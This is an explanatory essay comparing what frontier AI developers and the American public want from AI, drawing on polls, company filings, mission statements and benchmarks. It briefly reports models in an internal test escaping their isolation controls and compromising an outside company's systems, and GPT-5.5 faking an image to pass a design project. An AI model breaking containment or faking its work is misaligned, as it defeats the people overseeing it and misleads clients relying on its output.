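# Do frontier AI developers and the public want different things? The pace and direction of AI deployment

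## What would it mean for AI developers and the public to want different things?

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their executives decide, largely on their own authority, when to train a stronger system, what to train it for and when to sell it. Majorities in US opinion polls think AI is moving too fast. Developers and the public may want different things, as critics of the companies often conclude, but the polls alone cannot establish this, because an industry can move faster than the public wants even if most people in it would rather go slower.

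### Developers, pace and direction

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system. California's 2025 law on AI transparency, SB 53, defines the term more precisely. Under the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Because a fixed number becomes outdated as computers improve, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from 2027.

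Developing a system means training and testing it, and deploying it means putting it to use. The California law defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates research, internal deployment and external deployment. Most people encounter AI only after external deployment, but it can cause harm earlier. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in an internal test got past the controls isolating them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, an outside company. The California law also requires the largest developers to assess the catastrophic risks of models that only their own staff use.

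*Pace* is how quickly developers build more capable systems and put them into use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that in four years models went from hardly producing one sensible line of code to writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. If the same change had taken twelve years, the pace would have been a third as fast but the result the same. *Direction* is the choice of which abilities and uses come first. A developer can train a model to do a bookkeeper's whole job or to catch the errors in a bookkeeper's work. The skills overlap a good deal, but the first product replaces a worker and the second assists one. A person can easily have different views on pace and direction, such as wanting medical AI sooner and autonomous agents later, and a single survey question about speed will not capture this.

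### What a company wants, and what the public wants

A company's "goals" may mean its stated mission, the technical targets it trains and tests for, or whatever brings in income. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Few members of the public would object to that, so there would be almost no gap if the mission were the only measure. But Anthropic also has a legal duty to balance this purpose against the financial interests of its stockholders and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

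Technical targets are more specific and easier to disagree with. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reads the same filing as a business plan built on "closing the loop", which means using AI systems to help build better ones. He also reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals without this. Someone could endorse the whole mission and still not want AI systems to help build better AI systems.

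The leaders of an AI company can sincerely believe in its mission and still find that customers and investors pay for something else. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' money. Expectations in that race are so high that Mowshowitz counts Anthropic's revenue growth of 45 percent over three months as a poor result.

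"What the public wants" is also ambiguous. A *stated preference* is what people tell pollsters they want. A *considered preference* is what they want after learning about the matter and discussing it. Their *interests* are what would make their lives go better, whether or not they realize it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A patient in that position might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, still think so after a weekend of briefings and discussion, and yet have a strong interest in faster medical research. Conversely, someone who enjoys each new chatbot might be better off if the developer had spent another six months on its safeguards.

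Considered preferences are hard to measure, and comparing people who know more about AI with people who know less is not enough to find them. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, and scored their knowledge of current AI. Among high scorers, 79 percent called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of low scorers. This difference may not mean that learning about AI makes people more cautious, because the high scorers were also older, richer and more often college graduates, and any of that could explain it. To find a considered preference, a researcher has to survey people, inform them about AI, and then survey the same people again.

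Stated preferences come mainly from polls. In a *probability sample*, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which justifies generalizing from a few thousand people to a whole country. The *margin of error* is a distance on either side of the reported figure, wide enough that the range would contain the true figure in about 95 of 100 such samples. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from a probability-based panel with a margin of 2.9 percentage points, so a result of 60 percent would represent a range from 57.1 to 62.9 percent. A larger Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 people in 2024 had a margin of 1.6 points. The margin accounts only for chance differences in who is selected. Loaded questions can cause much larger errors, and so can differences between the people who take part and those who decline.

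### A gap in aims and a gap in outcomes

Developers and the public have a *gap in aims* when they want different things. A *gap in outcomes* is a difference between what the public wants and what happens, whatever developers want.

Some invented numbers show how far the two can come apart. Let 0 stand for no further advance in AI and 10 for the fastest advance anyone could manage. Suppose the median citizen wants a speed of 4, meaning that at least half the public wants 4 or less and at least half wants 4 or more. Developers would like 5. The actual speed is 9. The gap in aims is then 5 − 4 = 1, and the gap in outcomes is 9 − 4 = 5. In general,

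actual speed − public's wish = (actual speed − developers' wish) + (developers' wish − public's wish),

which here comes to 5 = 4 + 1. Four of the five points have nothing to do with any disagreement between developers and citizens. They come from whatever pushes developers past their own preferred speed, such as the fear that a rival will get there first.

In another case, developers would like a speed of 9 and the public wants 4, but strict regulation or a shortage of computer chips holds the actual speed to 5. The gap in aims is 5, but the gap in outcomes is only 1. The public has little to complain about as long as these limits last. Without them, both gaps would be 5.

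| Situation | Public wants | Developers want | Actual speed | Gap in aims | Gap in outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant developers in a race | 4 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| Eager developers, held back | 4 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Eager developers, unrestrained | 4 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

No survey of the public can show whether developers are reluctant racers or unrestrained enthusiasts, because the public wants 4 and gets 9 in both cases. But the two cases need different remedies. Reluctant racers would welcome a rule that held every company to 5, since it would give them what they already want. Enthusiasts would fight the rule or look for ways around it, so the public would need some power over them.

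To compare what developers and the public want, the relevant number for a developer is the speed it would pick for the whole industry, itself included. A company may prefer that everyone go at 5 and yet choose 9 for itself when its rivals are going at 9. If we used the speed each company chooses for itself, every company in a race would count as wanting to race, and we couldn't separate what it wants from what it does because of its rivals.

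Public statements are weak evidence of this number. A developer that races only reluctantly would offer to slow down if others did, but so would one that wants speed and manages its image well. A company in the lead also has a selfish reason to favor a slowdown that preserves everyone's current position, and Karpf points out that Amodei, who has called for a slowdown, runs the company that is currently winning. Choices that require a developer to give something up are more informative. A developer that supports a binding speed limit while it is behind, or gives up sales to run more safety tests, is probably not after speed for its own sake. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has at many points sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Those instances are the right kind of evidence if they hold up. There is reason to think a developer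 wants speed for its own sake if it keeps accelerating with no rival close behind, or lobbies against limits that would bind its competitors equally.

The views of AI staff offer further evidence, but they seem to conflict. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI if needed. But 52 percent of the AI and machine-learning workers in Bryson Gillette's sample supported unrestricted development, more than in any other group the firm listed. The letter's signatories were self-selected, the surveyed workers were a small part of the sample and may not have worked at frontier developers, and neither group sets company policy.

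### Why pace is a question of catastrophic risk

Disagreement about the right speed for AI causes more worry than similar disagreements about many other technologies because the feared harms are so large. California's legislators set the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Some researchers worry that AI could cause human extinction.

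Speed affects such risks partly because preventing them takes time. Amodei argues that if developers had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent it on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), they could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. Legislation is slower still, since Congress can take several years to act. Amodei also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. The faster capabilities advance, the more outdated a law written for today's systems will be by the time it takes effect.

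Slowing down is not always safer, though. Extra time helps only if someone can use it, and Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. Delay also harms people if AI would have cured their diseases.

Some harms cannot be undone. A carmaker that sells faulty brakes can recall the cars and compensate the injured, and the prospect of paying makes it careful. But Anthropic warns investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). If nobody could pay for the damage, the threat of having to pay would do much less to deter developers, and preventing harm would depend mainly on what developers and governments decide beforehand.

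Nolan notes that in the same filing, Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." People who don't accept that risk can decline to buy shares, but they would still be exposed to it. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the decision-maker an externality. Cures and cheaper goods would also reach people who never bought a share, so externalities don't prove that AI is moving too fast. They do mean that a developer's judgment of which risks are worth taking for itself is a poor guide to which are worth taking for everyone.

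### From the pause letter to the "clear disconnect"

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has gathered more than 31,000 signatures, brought wide attention to the complaint that companies were settling these questions alone. The signatories wanted to change the pace of AI development by pausing the training of models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and its direction by refocusing research on making existing systems safer, more accurate and easier to interpret. Such decisions, they wrote, "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders." Products already on the market could stay in use, the organizers explained in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, followed in 2023 with an open letter acknowledging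 the risk of extinction, and its *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes a statement of October 2025 as building on such letters. The 2025 signatories wanted a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, until there was both scientific consensus on its safety and "strong public buy-in." In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the organizers objected that companies were going ahead without "broad public consent." The 2025 statement thus made the public's agreement a separate condition, whereas the 2023 signatories had wanted outside experts to check the companies' work.

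That same month, the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reported "a clear disconnect" between the leading AI companies' stated mission and what Americans want. It contrasts the companies' open declarations that they are racing toward expert-level or superhuman AI with a survey in which most people wanted no superhuman AI before proof of safety, if ever. This is reasonable evidence of a gap in outcomes. Whether it also shows a gap in aims depends on whether the companies are racing because they want to or because they see no way to avoid it. The Future of Life Institute also accuses many of the companies of hampering efforts to create meaningful guardrails. That charge bears more directly on aims, because a developer that privately wanted a speed of 5 would have little reason to oppose a workable rule holding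 everyone to it.

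## What are frontier developers aiming at, and how fast are they moving?

Most frontier developers' mission statements, including Anthropic's, are easy to endorse because they don't specify a pace and only hint at a direction. Companies reveal more through the abilities they measure and advertise at each release, and through how much they spend on computing.

### What the mission statements commit to

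OpenAI has the longest public record of its aims. Its 2018 Charter said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition favors AI that can do jobs without human help. A system that made every doctor and bookkeeper twice as productive, but could do neither job unaided, would not count as AGI however much good it did. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But it said that it had to be at the cutting edge itself, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

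As a nonprofit, OpenAI must also describe its mission to the US tax authorities every year. Willison (2026) collected the wording for 2016 through 2024 in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. In 2016 OpenAI said it wanted to advance "digital intelligence" and help the world build safe AI, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In 2018 it dropped a line about openly sharing its plans. By 2021 it said it would build general-purpose AI itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely." For 2024 it cut the statement to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

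OpenAI's removal of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in its priorities than it seems, because the remaining sentence is the Charter's mission from six years earlier without the definition of AGI, and the Charter has a whole section on safety. The removal of the clause about financial return is harder to dismiss. OpenAI filed the new wording in late 2025, according to The Fletcher School, and Fortune (2026) reports that a recent restructuring left the nonprofit with a 26 percent stake in the business.

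OpenAI's ambitions have also grown. In 2023 OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans," which drops the Charter's reference to economically valuable work. By April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing about who would control superintelligence. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls for power over it to be spread widely and for democratic processes, "not just" AI labs, to settle the key decisions about AI. Taken at face value, this endorses the complaint that the pause letter's signatories made in 2023.

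Other developers' statements differ more in tone than in what they rule out. Google DeepMind's founders set out to "solve intelligence," and the company now describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity. xAI announced in 2023 that it wanted to understand the true nature of the universe, a goal compatible with nearly any product. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closest to disputing the direction of AI. In July 2025 he promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone and contrasted it with the aims of rivals who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work. In China, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, named AGI as his company's goal in a 2024 interview and defended publishing its models for anyone to download.

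Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Amodei hopes that a careful company can also pull its competitors toward safer practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." Faster AI development is therefore a known side effect of Anthropic's strategy, even if nobody there wants it.

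### What the companies measure

Developers use measurable targets to decide what to work on next, since none of these missions would help an engineer do that. In 2025 and 2026, the three dominant targets were long software tasks, paid professional work, and AI research.

The usual measure for software is the *time horizon*, devised by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Anthropic's launch posts also emphasize long tasks. The company introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model whose lead over Anthropic's other models grew as tasks became longer and more complex. TechSpot describes the follow-up, Fable 5.1, as aimed at customers with assignments larger than a single request. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives examples that include software migrations its engineers could not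 otherwise have done and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours.

Developers market their models for office work as able to operate a computer as an employee would. OpenAI advertised GPT-6 Astra as able to fill in forms, update customer records and organize a calendar. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent and took about 40 minutes per task, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes.

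Automating AI research is the target with the largest consequences for pace, because a model that does AI research could shorten the wait for every later model. Altman announced in October 2025 that OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Latent Space reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that the model was the intern he had wanted.

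### How a score becomes a product

Much of a current model's skill at long tasks comes from reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader has to be inexpensive to run, because there are so many attempts, and accurate, because the model will learn whatever earns points. Software suits this method well, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Nobody has a comparable test of whether a social worker handled a family visit well. Models therefore tend to improve fastest at tasks that are easy to score, and those are the abilities companies have ready to sell.

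Money influences which graders people build next. Writing good test tasks in chip design takes experts, and someone has to pay them. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a limited number of sectors, so their benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) covers chip design, trading, law and cybersecurity, among others, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. They give much of the credit for recent progress in specialist benchmarks to startups that build training environments for reinforcement learning. Tasks written to test models can therefore closely resemble the tasks used to train them.

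The revenue pays for more computing, and the cycle repeats. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. This cycle can lead to AI replacing animators before it helps care workers without anyone deciding that it should.

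The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a good check on this account. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, set out to measure how much paid freelance work AI agents can do alone. The index has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder, or about $600 each. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026). One client, for instance, wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a different stone, with a 3D model and photorealistic images.

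The agent receives the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. The first three rows after the launch figure come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November rows come from Anthropic.

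| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Equivalent out of 240 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each | about 21% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Better models account for only part of the rise. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety had also improved the agents' setup, giving them up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that critiqued the work until it passed or the budget ran out. A sixteenfold increase in about a year is still very fast.

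The index fits the claim that work that can be sold gets scored, because clients bought every project in it. It also gives no credit for partial help. An agent that saved a freelancer eight of those 11.5 hours but could not finish alone would score zero. The Center for AI Safety had good reason to design the index this way, since it wants to warn policymakers and the public about automation. But once a developer publishes its score at a launch, rivals have a reason to beat it, and they can do so only by replacing more of the freelancer's work. A published score does not prove that Anthropic trained its model for this kind of project.

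The other half of the slogan, that what can be scored gets trained, fits the evidence less well. Freelance design is hard to score automatically. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, it gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9 percent, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D model. If easy scoring were essential, models should have improved slowly at this kind of work. Perhaps skills carry over from coding and computer use, which are easier to score. The AI judge also ranked the models in nearly the right order, and a rough ranking may be enough for training, which mainly depends on picking the better of several attempts.

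Latent Space reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra. The Charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, but Astra matched professionals on about a fifth of the RLI's projects. Freelance design is only a small part of the economy, but results elsewhere are similar. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

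### Releases, progress and spending

The simplest measure of pace is the time between major releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, an average of 93 days apart. Fable 5 followed on June 9, 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic then released Fable 5.1 and, on November 9, Fable 5.2, so the three Fable releases were about 77 days apart on average. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026, with at least five numbered versions in between.

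Anthropic's pace of releases thus increased by roughly a fifth. This is weak evidence about capabilities, because a company decides which models get a new version number and can release a model long after it starts running it internally. Anthropic, for example, had at first judged its Mythos-class models too dangerous to release.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarizes the finding that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, and is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does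 not explain the acceleration.

The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 with other companies' models included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning should work best. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate. If so, outsiders who judge AI by the products they can use would underestimate its pace.

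Time horizons had already suggested faster progress earlier in 2026. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, or slightly more than threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons* puts the newer rate at about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months. It predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found no sign of that slowdown when it visited Anthropic, though METR's staff warn that such capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

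Capital spending indicates how fast companies expect to move. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, together planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, far more than in 2025. Some of the money goes to warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and Amazon and Microsoft build partly for other developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. But data centers take years to pay off, and their owners need capable models to use the capacity. Altman admits that it can "look weird" to buy so much computing power while revenue is relatively small, and attributes the decision to OpenAI's belief in universal prosperity.

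### The case for speed

The developers' best argument for moving quickly is that people will die if AI's benefits are delayed. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If a treatment would save 100,000 people a year, releasing it a year late would mean 100,000 preventable deaths, none of which would appear in an incident report. Faster growth and cheaper services would add to the benefits, and some savings have already arrived. Fable 5.2 costs less than its predecessor and produces text up to 30 percent faster. Altman wants vast infrastructure to make AI cheap enough for everyone to use a lot of it.

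Developers also doubt that holding back would make anyone safer. Amodei argues that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian states could build the technology first. Altman adds that society learns to handle AI by living with each new level of capability, so a company that withheld its systems for years and then released them all at once would leave people less prepared. Strong models can also help fix weaknesses that such models could be used to exploit, for example by finding flaws in widely used software before attackers do.

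The public could share much of this. Hardly anyone opposes cures, and a patient gains from one whatever the developer's motives were. But the argument from cures supports speed only where a lack of better AI is holding medicine back. If clinical trials are the slow part, a model that arrives six months earlier may save few lives. The argument also does little to justify automating ring design, unless both uses need the same general training. Developers could reasonably claim that they do, since they sell one model for many kinds of work.

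Growth appeals to people who expect a share of it. A business that pays less for animation gains, but the animator who loses the commission may not. Altman acknowledges that governments may need new economic models to let everyone take part, so the promise of universal prosperity depends on decisions that OpenAI cannot make.

Many citizens could share the worry about authoritarian states, but it is a reason to go faster than China and doesn't settle how fast both countries should go. A country with a secure lead could slow down somewhat and keep it, and Amodei, who now wants a slower pace, also wants strict controls on chip exports. Altman's point about learning by stages favors many small releases over one large one, but he also writes that society's adjustment "requires time," which is a reason to leave longer gaps between releases. On the earlier scale, where 0 was no further advance and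 10 the fastest possible, these arguments are strong reasons to reject 0 but give much less help in choosing between 5 and 9.

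## What does the public say about the speed of AI?

Pollsters usually ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right speed. They rarely ask how fast people would like it to develop. If AI is moving at 9 on the earlier scale from 0 to 10, a person who wants 8 and a person who wants 0 will both answer "too fast." When more than half give that answer, the median citizen wants AI to develop more slowly than it seems to be developing now. To find out how much more slowly, pollsters have to ask about slowing, pausing and stopping.

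### Too fast, about right or too slow

The Associated Press and the research organization NORC surveyed 2,140 American adults between September 24 and 28, 2026. Labow reports that 64 percent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too fast, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that another 27 percent called its development "about right."

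Two earlier polls gave nearly the same result. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February and let them answer that they were not sure (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The polling company YouGov asked 1,604 adult citizens a similar question for *The Economist* in late May (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
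|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, from Gottfried and colleagues | February 17–23 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| *Economist*, from YouGov | May 29–June 1 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, from Labow | September 24–28 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share of people who are worried is similar across the polls in the table, but the shares giving other answers vary. Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion, and 35 percent thought the pace was about right or too slow. In Pew's poll, 16 percent were unsure and only 21 percent thought the pace was about right or too slow. Perhaps people with no firm view choose "about right" when they feel they should give an answer. Among people with an opinion, the worried share rises to 75 percent in Pew's poll (63 out of 84) and stays at about 65 percent in AP-NORC's.

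Small differences between such polls mean little. When YouGov asked a similar question earlier in May, 71 percent said AI was moving too fast, compared with 65 percent three weeks later. Wording and chance are more likely explanations than a sudden change in opinion. It is safer to say that a little under two-thirds of Americans held this view throughout 2026, including months before executives of the leading companies called for a slowdown in September.

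People who dislike AI's effects don't always object to its speed. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico who expects people to overuse AI and grow lazy but isn't bothered by how fast it is moving. They also spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who pictures self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. A driver with that fear might well answer "too fast" when he really objects to AI's direction, since he would lose his job whether a driverless truck replaced him in 2028 or 2036.

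Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51 percent of 1,397 adults surveyed in March thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Surprise at the pace does not imply opposition to it, and some of these respondents may have been pleased.

### Slowing, pausing and stopping

Most people who want AI to move more slowly do not seem to want it to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which covers a poll published on September 18, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not end it. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were also optimistic about scientific advances, which would be a reason to continue. This puts the typical preference between the ends of the 0 to 10 scale, so "too fast" can't be read as a vote for 0.

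Voters also prefer caution when a pollster sets it against competition with China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of registered voters from December 2025. Eight in ten favored a careful approach to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. The wording favored caution because the careful option mentioned no downside. Voters who chose it might object if told that it meant falling behind those countries.

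Bryson Gillette asked about stronger measures in a survey for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The institute had a stake in the answers because it organized the pause letter. Participants first read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI. The institute reported that 73 percent supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe.

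These two majorities add up to 137 percent (73 plus 64), so at least 37 percent of the sample must have supported both slow development and no development for now. These respondents may have wanted developers to stop until they have proof and then proceed slowly, or they may have approved of anything that sounded safer than the present course. The Future of Life Institute has good evidence that few people like that course, but its 64 percent is weak evidence that a majority would choose a pause over a slowdown if they could have only one.

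Opposition was similar for the more advanced systems. Sixty-four percent wanted superhuman AI either delayed until it is proven safe and controllable or never built. For expert-level AI, 40 percent wanted to wait for proof and 17 percent wanted it never built. Only 5 percent favored building either kind as quickly as possible. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey from a year later in which more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

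People could mean different things by "until proven safe," depending on what they would accept as proof. The same answer could come from someone who expects convincing proof next year and wants a short delay, or from someone who thinks proof is impossible and wants a ban. No one can prove that a new drug or aircraft is free of all danger either, but people accept both after enough testing. About three-quarters of the same respondents wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals," with extensive testing before release, which suggests that many had in mind a demanding test that AI could pass.

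Certainty that AI will kill everyone does not explain the opposition. In YouGov's late-May poll, 22 percent of people agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die, and 50 percent disagreed. But someone can disagree and still think the risk is too high, just as they might refuse to board a plane with a one-in-twenty chance of crashing. The most supported reasons against advanced AI in the Future of Life Institute's survey were human extinction, along with human enfeeblement and the concentration of power among a few people, which could both happen without anyone dying.

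The same people can see a lot of good in AI. In YouGov's poll, 65 percent agreed that AI will open up new ways of doing things that nobody can yet imagine. The statement came from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, but YouGov did not tell respondents that.

### Priorities and trust

People's priorities for government action on AI suggest what they would want extra time for. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the US government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also considered economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly important. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

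Respondents rated each goal separately, so they did not have to choose between growth and control. Competition with China was still rated lowest, though it is President Donald Trump's stated reason for opposing a slowdown. Labow reports that 31 percent of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI.

Public concern about the speed of AI extends to investment. In February 2026, 54 percent of Americans told YouGov (2026) that companies were investing too much in AI, while 22 percent said the right amount and 4 percent too little. Opinion was more evenly divided on the government's promotion of AI. In December 2025, 45 percent of adults told CBS News (2025) that the Trump administration was focusing too much on promoting AI development, while 43 percent said about the right amount and 12 percent not enough.

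Companies that want to set the pace of AI themselves have little public trust. Gottfried and colleagues report that 59 percent of adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. Even more, 67 percent, doubted that the government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent. But people can doubt the government's ability to regulate AI and still want it to do more. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 74 percent thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 13 percent thought it was.

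Participants in the survey for the Future of Life Institute most wanted international scientific organizations and national regulators to determine how advanced AI develops. Independent scientific organizations came third and the companies building AI fourth. However, no scientific organization has the power to make a company wait. Voters who want a slower pace would need a party to deliver it, and Labow reports that 39 percent trust neither party on AI, while 23 percent prefer the Democrats and 21 percent the Republicans.

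### Differences by party, age and use

Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans say AI is developing too fast, but the gap between the parties varies by poll. In September, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans told AP-NORC this, a gap of 22 points. In YouGov's late-May poll, the gap was only five points, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans saying so. Independents were the least likely to agree, at 59 percent. Republicans may have moved away from this view over the summer as the president argued against slowing down, but the pollsters used different methods, so comparing their results can't establish that.

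Trust in the government to regulate AI follows partisanship more closely. Under a Democratic president in 2024, 70 percent of Republicans and 54 percent of Democrats doubted the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues show that by 2026, with a Republican in office, doubt had fallen to 61 percent among Republicans and risen to 74 percent among Democrats. Many respondents were probably thinking of the president at the time.

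Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their confidence in AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that the share of Democrats with confidence in AI to act in the public interest fell from 56 percent in late 2024 to 44 percent in August 2026, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 percent. The parties differed less on policy, with 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans wanting strict regulation. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), which covers September's Economist poll, also shows a partisan gap in attitudes toward the technology, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans considering the risks of AI very serious.

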